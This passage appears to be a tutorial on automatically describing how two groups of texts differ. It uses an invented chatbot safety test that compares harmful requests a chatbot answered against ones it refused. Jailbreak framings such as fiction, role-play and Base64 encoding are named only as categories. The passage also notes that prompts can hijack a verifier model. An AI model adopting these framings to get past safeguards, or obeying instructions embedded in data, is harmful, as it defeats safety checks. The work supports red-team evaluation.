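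The system started with 25 texts from each group, cut each text to at most 256 tokens, and removed texts until the prompt was under 3,200 tokens. All 50 texts fit only if they average fewer than 64 tokens. At the full 256 tokens, about six per group fit. Cutting safety prompts short is risky because a long jailbreak may set a scene for several hundred tokens before making the harmful request, and the proposer would then get only the scene.

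Zhong and colleagues also balanced the words in the samples. With 25 texts per group, no word could appear more than about six times more often in one sample than in the other. They did this to prevent descriptions like "uses the word 'hey' more often", which a word count can find. In the invented safety test, the rule might remove some prompts containing "story" or "character", and with them some of the evidence for the fiction description.

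The system kept building prompts from new samples until it had 60 candidates. It then repeated the process with the groups reversed to look for descriptions more common in the second group. A developer would want both directions, since a description such as "states the harmful request in the first sentence" might be typical of passing prompts.

Many candidates were still comparisons between groups. A part-of-speech tagger found the candidates with comparative words such as "happier", and GPT-3 rewrote them. "Sounds happier than those from Group B" became "sounds happy", and "contain longer sentences than those from group B" became "contain long sentences". The verifier could then check each candidate against a single text, but it had to judge how long a sentence must be to count as long.

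Some descriptions make a claim about a group without using a comparative word. When comparing airline reviews, for example, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Taken literally, this can only be true of American Airlines reviews, even if Delta's customers complain about rude staff just as often. The useful version leaves out the airline's name. For safety prompts, a similar mistake would be "tricks the chatbot into answering", which restates the label and can't be checked by reading the prompt alone.

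### A goal for the invented test

For the 2,000 harmful requests, the developer might write this goal:

> Groups A and B contain harmful requests sent to the same chatbot. Both groups cover the same subjects in the same proportions. I test chatbots for safety and want to know how the requests in Group A are worded or framed differently from those in Group B. Ignore what kind of harm they concern.

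The second sentence is true only if the developer has matched the groups by subject. The goal describes the texts but doesn't identify which group failed, so the proposer can't list tricks known to work on chatbots and assign them to the failing group.

A bad candidate would be "is more manipulative and asks about drugs". It is a comparison, it makes two claims, including one about the prompt's subject, and readers will disagree about what counts as manipulative. A good candidate would be "asks for a story or script in which a character explains how to do something". It makes one claim about framing that a reader can check against a single prompt. It is also more precise than "presents the request as fiction", so the verifier has less to interpret.

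### Whether the goal keeps descriptions relevant

Zhong and colleagues tested whether giving the proposer the user's goal makes its descriptions more relevant, using 100 real comparison problems, each with a different goal. For each problem, they took two descriptions from a proposer given the goal and two from one that wasn't. Three of the researchers rated each description's relevance to the goal without knowing which proposer it came from.

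| | Relevant | Indirectly relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the goal | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| Without the goal | 52% | 16% | 32% |

The raters agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.56), but each rated the descriptions written with a goal as more relevant. Including a goal also improved accuracy on SYND5, a set of synthetic problems with known answers.

The size of the effect depends on who rates the descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating from Zhong and colleagues rose from 1.20 without the goal to 1.68 with it. Crowdworkers' average rose only from 1.44 to 1.56, and GPT-4's from 1.12 to 1.49. Zhong and colleagues trust their own ratings more because crowdworkers can be careless. They may well be right, since the crowdworkers' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. But they also designed the system and wrote the goals, so their ratings may show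 a larger benefit than an outside user would see.

None of the problems in this test was about a chatbot's safety failures. The raters also judged relevance separately from truth, so a description could get full marks for relevance even if it didn't fit one group more often than the other.

### Descriptions that don't come from the samples

A proposer that knows the goal can write plausible descriptions without reading any texts. Liu, Yu and He (2025), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, measured how much the texts add. They had GPT-4o write descriptions for five classification tasks, with either 30 labeled examples in the prompt or none, and then used each description to classify new cases. The tasks involved fake hotel reviews, funny Reddit posts, unhealthy online comments, chest X-rays and questions about images.

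The examples made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 62.7% with them and 62.1% without, and the best of five descriptions averaged 68.6% either way. The test sets were balanced, so an accuracy of 62% corresponds to a validity of about 0.24 if the model classified by the description alone. Results were similar for Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even swapping the labels on the examples usually changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than three percentage points, although its accuracy on the hotel reviews fell by about 4.5 points.

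Of the five tasks, the image questions are the closest to a safety test, because they were grouped by whether GPT-4o had hallucinated an object. The best description scored 63.8% with examples and 63.7% without. Two more elaborate ways of using examples gave conflicting results. Accuracy was higher with examples when GPT-4o revised its descriptions after seeing cases the descriptions had misclassified (65.6% against 61.7%), and lower when it revised them according to a ranking (63.7% against 66.9%).

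Liu and colleagues chose widely studied tasks, and they attribute the result to the models having trained on a lot of relevant material. Jailbreaks are widely discussed too, so a proposer would probably suggest "presents the request as fiction" without reading any safety prompts. That description could still be correct, and the verifier checks it against the prompts. Liu and colleagues found that labeled data did help with choosing between descriptions. The concern is that familiar tricks will fill the list of candidates, so the verifier will never receive a description of a new kind of failure.

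The finding also complicates the relevance test, because a goal may improve relevance partly by prompting the proposer to repeat what people usually say about such data. A developer can check for this by running the proposer once with the goal and no prompts, and once with the two groups swapped. Descriptions that appear every time depend little on the samples.

### Training a proposer on its own best guesses

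Because checking a description is easier than thinking of one, Zhong and colleagues could train a proposer without human-written answers. A model writes several descriptions of the same two groups, then acts as verifier and estimates the validity of each one on the texts in the prompt. They then train the model on each prompt paired with its highest-scoring description.

Zhong and colleagues could not fine-tune text-davinci-003, so they fine-tuned Flan-T5, a smaller open model, on much easier problems. Each problem had two groups of four texts. If the groups were four animals and four household objects, for example, a good description would be "mentions an animal". They trained the model on the best of eight descriptions for each of 30,000 problems, then tested it on text from different sources.

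Average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 according to the model's own checks, and from 0.07 to 0.10 according to human raters. The human-rated gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but it is a fifth as large, so most of the apparent improvement came from descriptions that the model scored too high. The same could happen with safety prompts, perhaps to a greater degree if the model misjudges a whole style of prompt. This training also ignores relevance, so it could reward a valid description of an irrelevant difference.

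### Common faults in candidates

The proposer can list the same idea more than once in different words. Given one set of airline reviews, Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system returned one description about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff. In a small preliminary comparison on Wikipedia text, text-davinci-003 wrote four to six valid descriptions per pair of groups and the researchers wrote two to four, but about a third of the model's valid descriptions were variations on another one. If 20 of 60 candidates are repeats, the verifier answers 40,000 unnecessary questions about the 2,000 prompts in the invented test. Repeats can also take the place of other findings in a short final list.

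Vague wording is harder to detect because the verifier still returns an answer. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions people" fits "I woke up this morning." Zhong and colleagues suggest having a language model reword such descriptions, here to "mentions one or more humans". For safety prompts, words like "manipulative" and "suspicious" need similar rewording, because otherwise a description's validity depends heavily on how the verifier interprets them.

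The proposer may also focus on a single text. Zhong and colleagues noticed that even the fine-tuned GPT-3 sometimes "rants" about one sample. One such candidate discussed the word "turned" and what it implied about the weather. A proposer reading jailbreaks might write "mentions a grandmother's bedtime stories" because of one memorable prompt. If that description fits one of the 400 failing prompts and no passing ones, its validity is 0.0025, and the verifier will easily reject it.

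A description that makes two claims can hide a real difference between the groups. "Presents the request as fiction" has a validity of 0.15. If half the fiction prompts in each group also ask for numbered steps, "Presents the request as fiction and asks for numbered steps" fits 60 of the 400 failing prompts and 120 of the 1,600 passing ones, so its validity is only 0.075. The numbered steps are unrelated to failure among the fiction prompts, but including them makes the fictional framing look half as important. Splitting the description and checking each claim separately avoids this problem.

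### When the proposer or verifier refuses

Both models have to read harmful requests, and their safety training can make them refuse. Liu and colleagues' data was much milder than a set of jailbreaks, but the default version of GPT-4o still rejected some requests for safety reasons, so they used an earlier version for those. Refusals also occur in tasks like the verifier's. In an example from *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), a small Llama model asked to say whether a text was toxic replied, "I cannot generate text that is toxic."

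If a pipeline counts every reply other than "yes" as "no", the verifier's refusals can create a false difference between failing and passing prompts. The verifier is likely to refuse blunt requests, and the target model probably refused many of the same ones, which makes them passing prompts. Suppose the verifier refuses 5% of failing prompts and 20% of passing prompts, and a description truly fits half of each group. If refusals are unrelated to the description within each group, the description appears to fit 47.5% of failing prompts and 40% of passing ones, so its measured validity is 0.075 when it should be zero.

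Models differ a lot in how they handle harmful text. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages, each with nine tasks such as translating, summarizing or explaining it. On average, Qwen3 produced harmful output on 3.9 of the nine tasks per passage and Llama 3 on 0.2. These results suggest that a developer should try several models before choosing a proposer, although they aren't refusal rates, because a model can also complete a task without producing anything harmful. Telling the models to perform a safety check greatly reduced harmful output, so a similar instruction in the proposer's prompt might cause more refusals.

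Chu and colleagues want models to stop when they come across harmful material, as a professional translator should. But a developer studying failures needs the model to keep reading. Training a model to stop could make it less useful as a proposer, unless it also learns to tell describing a harmful request from carrying it out.

Researchers who have models rewrite toxic text as harmless text have also run into refusals. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o because GPT-4o mini wrongly refused less often, but some texts still triggered safety responses. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) used a separate classifier, trained on synthetic refusals, to filter refusals out. Filtering is not enough for a verifier, because if the refused prompts are mostly blunt ones, removing them changes the passing group. It is better to count refusals separately for each group and send the affected prompts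 to another model or a person.

Many safety prompts are instructions to a language model, so a proposer or verifier could follow a prompt instead of describing it. For example, a prompt that ends "answer only yes" might make the verifier answer "yes" for every description. A simple check is to give the verifier a plainly false description, such as "is written in Latin", and look for prompts that still get a "yes".

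### What longer contexts have changed

Many current models accept 128,000 tokens or more, about 60 times as many as the 2022 proposer did. If the 2,000 prompts in the invented test average 60 tokens, the exploration half would total 60,000 tokens and fit in a single request. Larger samples make real differences easier to see. With 25 random prompts from each group instead of five, the chance that fiction is more common in the failing sample rises from 58% to about 87%.

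A model that can read all the prompts may still compare them inaccurately. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about long collections of text, such as which label is the most common. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The individual texts were easy to label, but models struggled to find the relevant ones and combine the results. More reasoning didn't reliably help. A higher reasoning setting made little difference for GPT-5 nano beyond 64,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 often used up its token limit before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and may do better.

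Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could, in theory, solve their synthetic tasks by having a model label each text separately and then adding up the labels. The verifier does essentially this, so a long context reduces the need for many small samples more than it reduces the need for a verifier. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) also uses a separate proposer and scorer. It describes direct comparison of large image datasets as still infeasible, so its proposer sees a subset of each dataset and the scorer rates the candidates on all the images.

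## How the verifier checks a description against individual prompts

A proposer that reads five prompts from each group will find many differences that aren't real. Suppose "asks for numbered steps" fits 30% of failing prompts and 30% of passing ones in the invented test. In random samples of five from each group, the description fits more failing prompts than passing ones 36% of the time, and at least two more 15% of the time. The proposer can't distinguish these chance differences from real ones. On all 2,000 prompts, the description's measured validity would be within 0.05 of zero about 95% of the time.

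This check makes a large difference when the proposer is weak. Zhong and colleagues tested their 2022 system with an untrained proposer on 54 general text classification tasks. The system matched a human-written description on 11 tasks with the verifier and 4 without it.

### Comparing two texts at a time

The 2022 verifier reads one text from each group and decides whether the description fits the first text better. It is a version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. The model receives a passage containing "sentence A" and "sentence B", followed by a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?"

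A model may tend to answer "yes", or to favor whichever text comes first. The system therefore asks about each pair twice, swapping the texts the second time. The paper writes $V(s,x_1,x_0)$ for the verifier's answer to whether description $s$ fits $x_1$ better than $x_0$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (This $V$ is a single answer, not validity.) The score for the pair is

$$\hat{h}_s(x_1,x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s,x_1,x_0) - V(s,x_0,x_1) + 1\big).$$

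A pair scores 1 if the verifier picks the failing prompt in both orders, and 0 if it picks the passing prompt in both. If the verifier gives the same yes-or-no answer in both orders, either the two answers contradict each other or it found no difference, and the pair scores ½. A verifier that always answered yes would give every description an average of ½, so this bias can't make one description look better than another.

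The system averages this score over 400 random pairs for each candidate and ranks the candidates by their averages. With 60 candidates and two questions per pair, this takes 48,000 questions. For the fiction description, whose true score is 0.575, the standard error from sampling 400 pairs is about 0.015. That is small enough to distinguish it from a worthless description, which would score 0.5, but too large to rank it reliably against one that scores 0.56.

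Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned UnifiedQA on the texts they had generated to train the proposer. For each description, they drew 30 pairs, each with one text that fit and one that didn't, and trained the model to output "yes" for one order of the pair and "no" for the other. They then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones to improve the model's performance on unfamiliar text.

To test the verifier by itself, Zhong and colleagues gave it the human-written description for each of the 54 tasks and measured how well it separated the two classes. Fine-tuning and using a larger model both raised the average score, but it remained well below 1. They concluded that the ranking was imperfect. They expected larger models to do better, and current models are far larger than their verifier.

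Comparing pairs works well for descriptions such as "is longer in sentence length", because nobody has to decide how long counts as long. But it doesn't show whether a particular prompt fits the description, so a developer can't use the results to calculate coverage or an error ratio, or to find the matching prompts and read them.

### Scoring one text at a time

The 2023 system, D5, checks a description against each text separately. It estimates validity with the earlier formula, using Flan-T5's answers $T'(h,x)$ in place of human ones. The texts come from the exploration half of the data.

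For the human version, $T$, Zhong and colleagues showed three crowdworkers a description and a text. Each worker chose from "certainly yes" (scored 1), "likely yes" (0.75), "neutral" (0.5), "likely no" (0.25) and "certainly no" (0). They could also answer "confusing", which counts as two scores of 0.5, so it pulls the average closer to 0.5 than "neutral" does. If two workers answer "certainly yes" and the third answers "confusing", the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. If the third answers "neutral" instead, the average is 0.83.

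The instructions also warned workers about the halo effect, which here means accepting a description because the text fits a related one. One example paired the description "mentions that the breakfast is good on the airline" with a review that praised the staff and the flight. The correct answer is "certainly no" because the review never mentioned food. A verifier reading safety prompts could make the same mistake by deciding that a prompt presents its request as fiction because it says "I am a nurse". The user may be pretending, and pretense often occurs alongside fiction, but the prompt doesn't present the request as fiction.

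Zhong and colleagues collected crowdworker ratings for 3,138 pairs of a description and a text, and fine-tuned Flan-T5 on them. To choose the pairs, they had three models answer first, then sampled equally from each model's yeses and noes. Otherwise, most pairs might have been easy noes. They also split the comparison problems into three parts and checked each part with a verifier trained only on ratings from the other two.

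### Why the two scores usually agree

When each text either fits a description or doesn't, pairwise accuracy is $(1+V)/2$, where $V$ is again validity, so comparing pairs and scoring single texts give the same information. To see why, let $f$ and $p$ again be the shares of failing and passing prompts that fit. In a random pair, the description points to the failing prompt if only that one fits, which has probability $f(1-p)$. If both fit or neither does, the pair is a tie and counts as half. The pairwise accuracy is therefore

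$$CA = f(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[fp + (1-f)(1-p)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-p).$$

In the clinic example, 30% of patients on drug A and 10% of those on drug B mention paranoia, so the validity is 0.20. Using the description to choose between the patients in each pair gives the right patient in 27% of pairs, the wrong one in 7%, and a tie in 66%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60, which is ½ + 0.20/2.

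The equation holds only when the verifier answers yes or no, so a developer shouldn't use it to convert one measure to the other when the answers are graded. For descriptions from 2023, such as "references pop culture", Zhong and colleagues also reported how often a random text from the first group got a higher rating than one from the second. That description had a validity of 0.21, for which the equation would give 0.605, but the reported figure was 0.73. If one text is rated 0.6 and the other 0.5, the pair adds only 0.1 to the difference in averages but counts as a full win for the first text.

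### Removing descriptions that are too vague

Scoring single texts requires a description that makes clear which texts fit it, and some descriptions don't. *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis* (Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that looks for these unclear descriptions before the main check. Its system, ASICS (Automated System Input Categorization Scheme), sorts the questions people ask a language model into categories and reports how well the model does on each.

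ASICS has three parts, all language models. The proposer reads batches of questions and writes categories, each with a title and a short description. The falsifier checks each category against 20 random questions, one at a time. For each question, it explains its reasoning and then answers "aligned", "unaligned" or "uncertain". If it answers "uncertain" for two or more of the 20, ASICS discards the category. For each remaining category, the scorer answers yes or no to whether each question in the full set matches, and ASICS calculates the target model's success rate on the matching questions.

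The falsifier removed the category "Synthesizing Knowledge from Hypothetical Constructs or Abstract Scenarios" because it is unclear what makes a scenario abstract. In one run on 1,000 questions, the proposer wrote 128 categories, and 67 remained after ASICS removed those with more than 10% uncertain answers. Removing duplicates and categories with ordinary success rates left seven.

The filter is rough because it uses only twenty questions. A category on which the falsifier is uncertain 10% of the time has a 61% chance of being discarded. The chance is 6% at an uncertainty rate of 2%, and 99% at 28%, which was the rate for a discarded category about "multi-step problem solving". The filter also relies on the model to recognize its own uncertainty. A model might confidently apply "is manipulative" to every prompt while using a boundary that the developer would not have chosen.

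Removing vague descriptions makes sense because models and people disagree most where people disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with three human coders. It set aside each coder in turn and found that the models matched that coder much less often on texts where the other two disagreed. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions, not to errors specific to the models. A better-worded description may therefore help a pipeline more than a better verifier.

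The scorer's instructions are lenient. A question counts as a match if it has any connection to the category, and under the falsifier's prompt, the category needn't be the main point of the question. This catches most true matches but also produces false ones. For example, "presents the request as fiction" might match a blunt request that mentions a film.

### How often the ASICS scorer agrees with people

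Sobhani and colleagues tested the scorer, Claude 3 Opus, on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. None of the tests used safety prompts. In most of them, annotators saw a category and two questions, one that Claude had accepted as a match and one that it had rejected. They chose the better match without knowing Claude's decisions. In the remaining test, they saw one question at a time and decided whether it matched the category. Claude had accepted half of these questions. In every test, the annotators' majority vote counted as the correct answer.

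| Questions | Annotators | Task | Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | Crowdworkers | Choose between two questions | 321 | 92% |
| GSM8K | Crowdworkers | Choose between two questions | 100 | 85% |
| GSM8K | Three engineering graduate volunteers | Choose between two questions | 450 | 92% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human annotators | Accept or reject one question | 200 | 83% |

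Random answers would score 50% on either task. If every question either clearly matched or clearly didn't, and annotators guessed whenever a pair was tied, expected agreement would also be the same on both tasks. The higher figure for pairs on Chatbot Arena suggests that people can often tell which question matches better even when they would accept both or reject both, although the two tests may have used different categories. A scorer can therefore do well on pairs but put the cutoff between matching and not matching in the wrong place. Validity depends on that cutoff, so 83% is the more relevant figure.

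Claude agreed with the majority of the volunteers more often than the volunteers agreed with each other (92% against 85%). A majority vote removes some individual mistakes and is easier to agree with, so this doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than a volunteer. Sobhani and colleagues acknowledge that other models might agree with people less. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in several later experiments but didn't report how well it agreed with people.

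The annotators in these tests didn't see Claude's answers, because people who only have to correct mistakes may leave a plausible label unchanged. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had two annotators review a model's yes-or-no labels for the emotions in 40 text fragments. They agreed with the model 70–80% of the time, but they could see its labels, so the figure may be too high. A developer testing a verifier should hide its answers from the annotators.

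### What verifier errors do to validity

To see how mistakes affect validity, it helps to separate two kinds. Sensitivity is the share of prompts that truly fit a description for which the verifier says yes. Specificity is the share of prompts that truly don't fit for which it says no. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for a model that marks answers as correct or incorrect, and it works the same way here. With sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, the share of failing prompts that appear to fit is

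$$f_{\text{measured}} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,f + (1 - q_0),$$

and the same holds for passing prompts with $p$ in place of $f$. If the verifier is equally accurate in both groups, the last term cancels out when one share is subtracted from the other:

$$V_{\text{measured}} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(f - p).$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.85. The factor is then 0.75, so a true validity of 0.20 shrinks to 0.15. If the true shares are 30% and 10%, the verifier's estimates are 37.5% and 22.5%.

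The verifier's mistakes also distort coverage and the error ratio. Suppose a test has 400 failing and 1,600 passing prompts, and the description truly fits 30% of the failing prompts and 10% of the passing ones. That is 120 failing and 160 passing prompts, so the error ratio is 0.75. The verifier would instead count 150 and 360, which gives an error ratio of 0.42. Coverage would rise from 30% to 37.5%, even though the description would appear to separate the groups less well.

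The verifier's errors compound the judge's, which in the earlier example reduced every validity to 87.5% of its true value. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, their factors multiply to about 0.66, so a true validity of 0.20 appears as 0.13.

The verifier's factor depends on how hard each description is to check, whereas the judge's was the same for all of them. A description with a true validity of 0.20 and a factor of 0.5 has a measured validity of 0.10. A clearer one with a true validity of 0.12 and a factor of 0.95 has a measured validity of 0.114, so it ranks higher even though it separates the groups less well. Rewording the first description might move it up the list without changing what it describes.

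The 83% agreement in the ASICS test isn't enough to calculate this factor. Suppose the scorer answers yes to 10% of all questions. The factor is 0.96 if all its errors are wrong yeses, but 0.25 if they are all wrong noes, because noes are nine times as common and the scorer would be missing most of the questions that fit. Both cases give 83% agreement on a sample with equal numbers of yeses and noes. To calculate the factor, a developer needs the error rate for each answer and how common each answer is in the full data.

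### When the verifier is less accurate on one group

Like the judge's errors, the verifier's can create a false difference if they are more common in one group. Suppose 20% of failing prompts and 20% of passing prompts present the request as fiction, so the true validity is zero. The failing group contains more long jailbreaks, and under a lenient rule, a long prompt has more places where something might look like fiction. The verifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 in both groups, but a specificity of 0.75 on failing prompts and 0.85 on passing ones. It then says yes to

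- 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 38% of failing prompts, and
- 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 30% of passing prompts.

The measured validity is 0.08, all of it from verifier errors. If fiction were slightly more common among passing prompts, at 25%, the true validity would be −0.05, but the measured validity would still be about 0.04.

A model's accuracy can differ by much more than this between two groups of texts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and calculated $q_0+q_1-1$ separately for answers from two models. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. The scores for math questions were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. Grading exam answers is a different task from checking descriptions against safety prompts,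 but a verifier's accuracy could plausibly vary as much between blunt requests and elaborate jailbreaks.

If a developer knows the error rates, the formula can be reversed. Lee and colleagues use a correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which for the failing group is

$$f = \frac{f_{\text{measured}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The correction turns the reported 37.5% and 22.5% back into 30% and 10%. The verifier's error rates have to come from human labels, and they may differ between descriptions. If people labeled 100 prompts that fit the description and 100 that don't, and the verifier were equally accurate on failing and passing prompts, the corrected validity would be 0.20, with a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.23. This interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only 2,000 prompts.

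But assuming equal accuracy is risky. Fiedler found a case in which a correction using the same error rates for both target models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. In one set of his simulations, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one once the accuracy gap was large enough. It is safer to label 200 prompts from each group and estimate the error rates separately, but this widens the interval for the corrected validity to about 0.20 ± 0.11. A different method, PPI++, did better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the human labels for each group and uses the model's answers only to reduce the sampling error.

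### Model estimates and human estimates in D5

The 2023 paper compared the validity estimated by a model with the validity estimated by people for 13 descriptions, all from general text. They include the following:

| Description | Model's estimate | Human estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| "mentions children or family" | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| "mentions lack of legroom" | 0.38 | 0.16 |
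| "has an informal tone", with examples | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Keywords about business, finance or trading | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Vivid imagery and metaphors that convey a feeling | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The model's estimate was higher than the human estimate for all 13, averaging 0.29 against 0.12. The gap was small for coronavirus and families, which are easy to recognize, and largest for vivid imagery, where the model's estimate was five times the human one. But the gap was also large for business keywords, so vague wording can't be the only cause.

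The two sets of estimates put the descriptions in a similar order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean the same order). Zhong and colleagues call the model's estimates "informative yet unreliable". With only 13 descriptions, the correlation is uncertain, and its rough 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. From 3,296 descriptions, the researchers picked 21 that seemed relevant and likely to hold up, then kept the 13 whose human estimates passed a significance test. Because of this selection, the gap between the model's and the human estimates may well be larger for a typical description.

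The model's estimates may be too high because of a halo effect, in which the verifier accepts texts that merely resemble the description. If such texts are more common in one group, the difference between the groups will look larger than it is. Errors equally common in both groups can't be the cause, because they would make the estimates too low. Luck probably isn't the main explanation either, since most of the estimates rest on so many texts that chance differences would be tiny.

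The human estimates may also be too low. Careless crowdworkers shrink a difference in the same way as an inaccurate verifier, and answers of "neutral" or "confusing" pull both groups toward the middle. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't establish that 0.08 is the true value and 0.24 is three times too high. Still, a developer has reason to distrust the size of a model-estimated validity, even when the order of the descriptions seems right.

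### The cost of checking

The verifier checks every candidate description against every prompt, so 60 candidates and 2,000 prompts require 120,000 checks. A verifier that explains its reasoning each time, as in ASICS, writes 120,000 short explanations. D5's smaller verifier answered without explanations and took about two hours per comparison problem on a single A100 graphics processor.

Human checking costs far more. The human estimates for the 21 descriptions cost about $1,500, or roughly $70 per description, even though each used fewer than 200 texts. At that rate, checking 60 candidates by hand would cost over $4,000. Zhong and colleagues suggest using the model's answers to choose which texts people should label, to get the same precision with fewer human labels.

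A developer can also use fewer model calls by checking in two rounds. The first round might use the 200 failing exploration prompts and 200 passing ones, which takes 24,000 questions for 60 candidates. With a perfect verifier, dropping every candidate with measured validity below 0.05 would remove the fiction description less than 1% of the time, and would remove about 86% of the descriptions that truly fit 30% of both groups. If 15 candidates remain, checking them on the 1,000 held-out prompts takes another 15,000 questions, for a total of 39,000. Running a falsifier first adds 1,200 questions, at 20 per candidate, which is worthwhile if it removes even a few vague candidates.

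### Descriptions that need an expert

Some descriptions are clear but hard for most people to check. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms", which they think takes medical training to judge reliably in reports of drug use. Another example is whether a contract contains an irrevocable license grant, which requires a lawyer to judge. They left such descriptions out of the human comparison.

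Checking a description against a safety prompt will often require knowledge that crowdworkers lack. For example, a crowdworker may not be able to tell whether a prompt "asks for a precursor to a nerve agent" because they don't recognize the chemical's name. A language model may recognize it more often, but the developer can't confirm this by comparing the model's answers with the crowdworkers', because the model might be right when they differ. A chemist needs to check at least a sample of the prompts on which they disagree.

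Even experts can disagree, especially on matters of interpretation. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language, such as praise and criticism, using categories from a specialized linguistic theory. Agreement was too low for either the human or the model annotations to serve as reliable training data. The paper recommends validating model annotations separately for each new task, particularly specialized or subjective ones.

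The researchers also struggled to assess the labels because they didn't know which words the annotators had focused on. They suggest having annotators mark the expression that led to each label. A verifier could likewise quote the part of the prompt that supports each "yes", so that an expert could check that part without reading the whole jailbreak. The expert would still need to read some complete prompts that got a "no", because the verifier has no passage to quote when it misses a match.

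## Deciding which descriptions to accept

The verifier's answers show how many failing prompts and how many passing prompts fit each candidate description. The developer has to use these counts to decide which differences are probably real and which of the real ones are worth reporting.

### Four measures from two counts

Suppose the developer runs a second test on 2,000 new requests. Again 400 fail and 1,600 pass, but this time "presents the request as fiction" fits 120 failing prompts and only 160 passing ones. If the verifier's answers are right, then:

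- Validity is 120/400 − 160/1,600 = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.
- Coverage is 120/400 = 0.30.
- The error ratio is 120/160 = 0.75.
- The failure rate among fiction prompts is 120/280, or 43%, compared with 20% for all prompts.

Validity measures how well the description separates the two groups. Coverage measures how much of the problem it accounts for. Making the chatbot handle every fiction prompt safely would eliminate 120 of the 400 failures. The failure rate measures how often the chatbot fails on harmful requests written as fiction. It doesn't measure how many harmless stories a filter on fiction would block, because the test contains only harmful requests. The error ratio $r$ carries the same information as the failure rate, which equals $r/(1+r)$.

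The measures are linked. If $C$ is coverage and $r_0$ is the ratio of failing to passing prompts in the whole test (here 400/1,600 = 0.25), then

$$V = C\left(1 - \frac{r_0}{r}\right).$$

For fiction, this gives 0.30 × (1 − 0.25/0.75) = 0.20. A high validity therefore requires both wide coverage and an error ratio well above the test's average. Some invented descriptions show how far the measures can diverge:

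| Description | Failing | Passing | Validity | Coverage | Error ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Presents the request as fiction | 120 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Gives background before the request | 320 | 960 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Uses full sentences | 380 | 1,440 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Encodes the request in Base64 | 12 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 6.00 | 86% |

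"Gives background" has the same validity as the fiction description, but prompts that give background are only slightly riskier than average. "Uses full sentences" covers nearly every failure because it fits nearly every prompt. Prompts in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, almost always get a harmful answer in this example but account for only 3% of the failures.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) introduced coverage and the error ratio in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* to choose which failures to warn users about. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. They say the right minimum depends on the stakes, and that 0.33 might deserve a warning in medical diagnosis. They recommend agreeing on a minimum with the people affected, or reporting results for a range of minimums.

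A fixed minimum works poorly when models differ in overall accuracy. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, every subject passed the 0.5 minimum for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the minimum didn't single out any. On 4,900 school mathematics problems labeled by skill, five skills passed for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only one for the more accurate GPT-4o. None of these were safety prompts, but a fixed minimum would also work poorly for a chatbot that rarely fails. Suppose it fails on 40 of 2,000 prompts, and a description fits 10 of the failures and 90 passing prompts. The error ratio is 0.11, so the 0.5 minimum would reject the description, even though the prompts it fits fail five times as often as the average prompt. Comparing $r$ with $r_0$ would reveal this.

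The error ratio and the failure rate also depend on the mix of prompts. If the developer matches the groups and keeps only 400 passing prompts, of which 40 are fiction, the error ratio rises to 3 and the apparent failure rate to 75%, while validity and coverage stay the same. The developer should therefore calculate failure rates on the full test, even after using matched groups to look for descriptions.

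### Why 60 candidates produce chance findings

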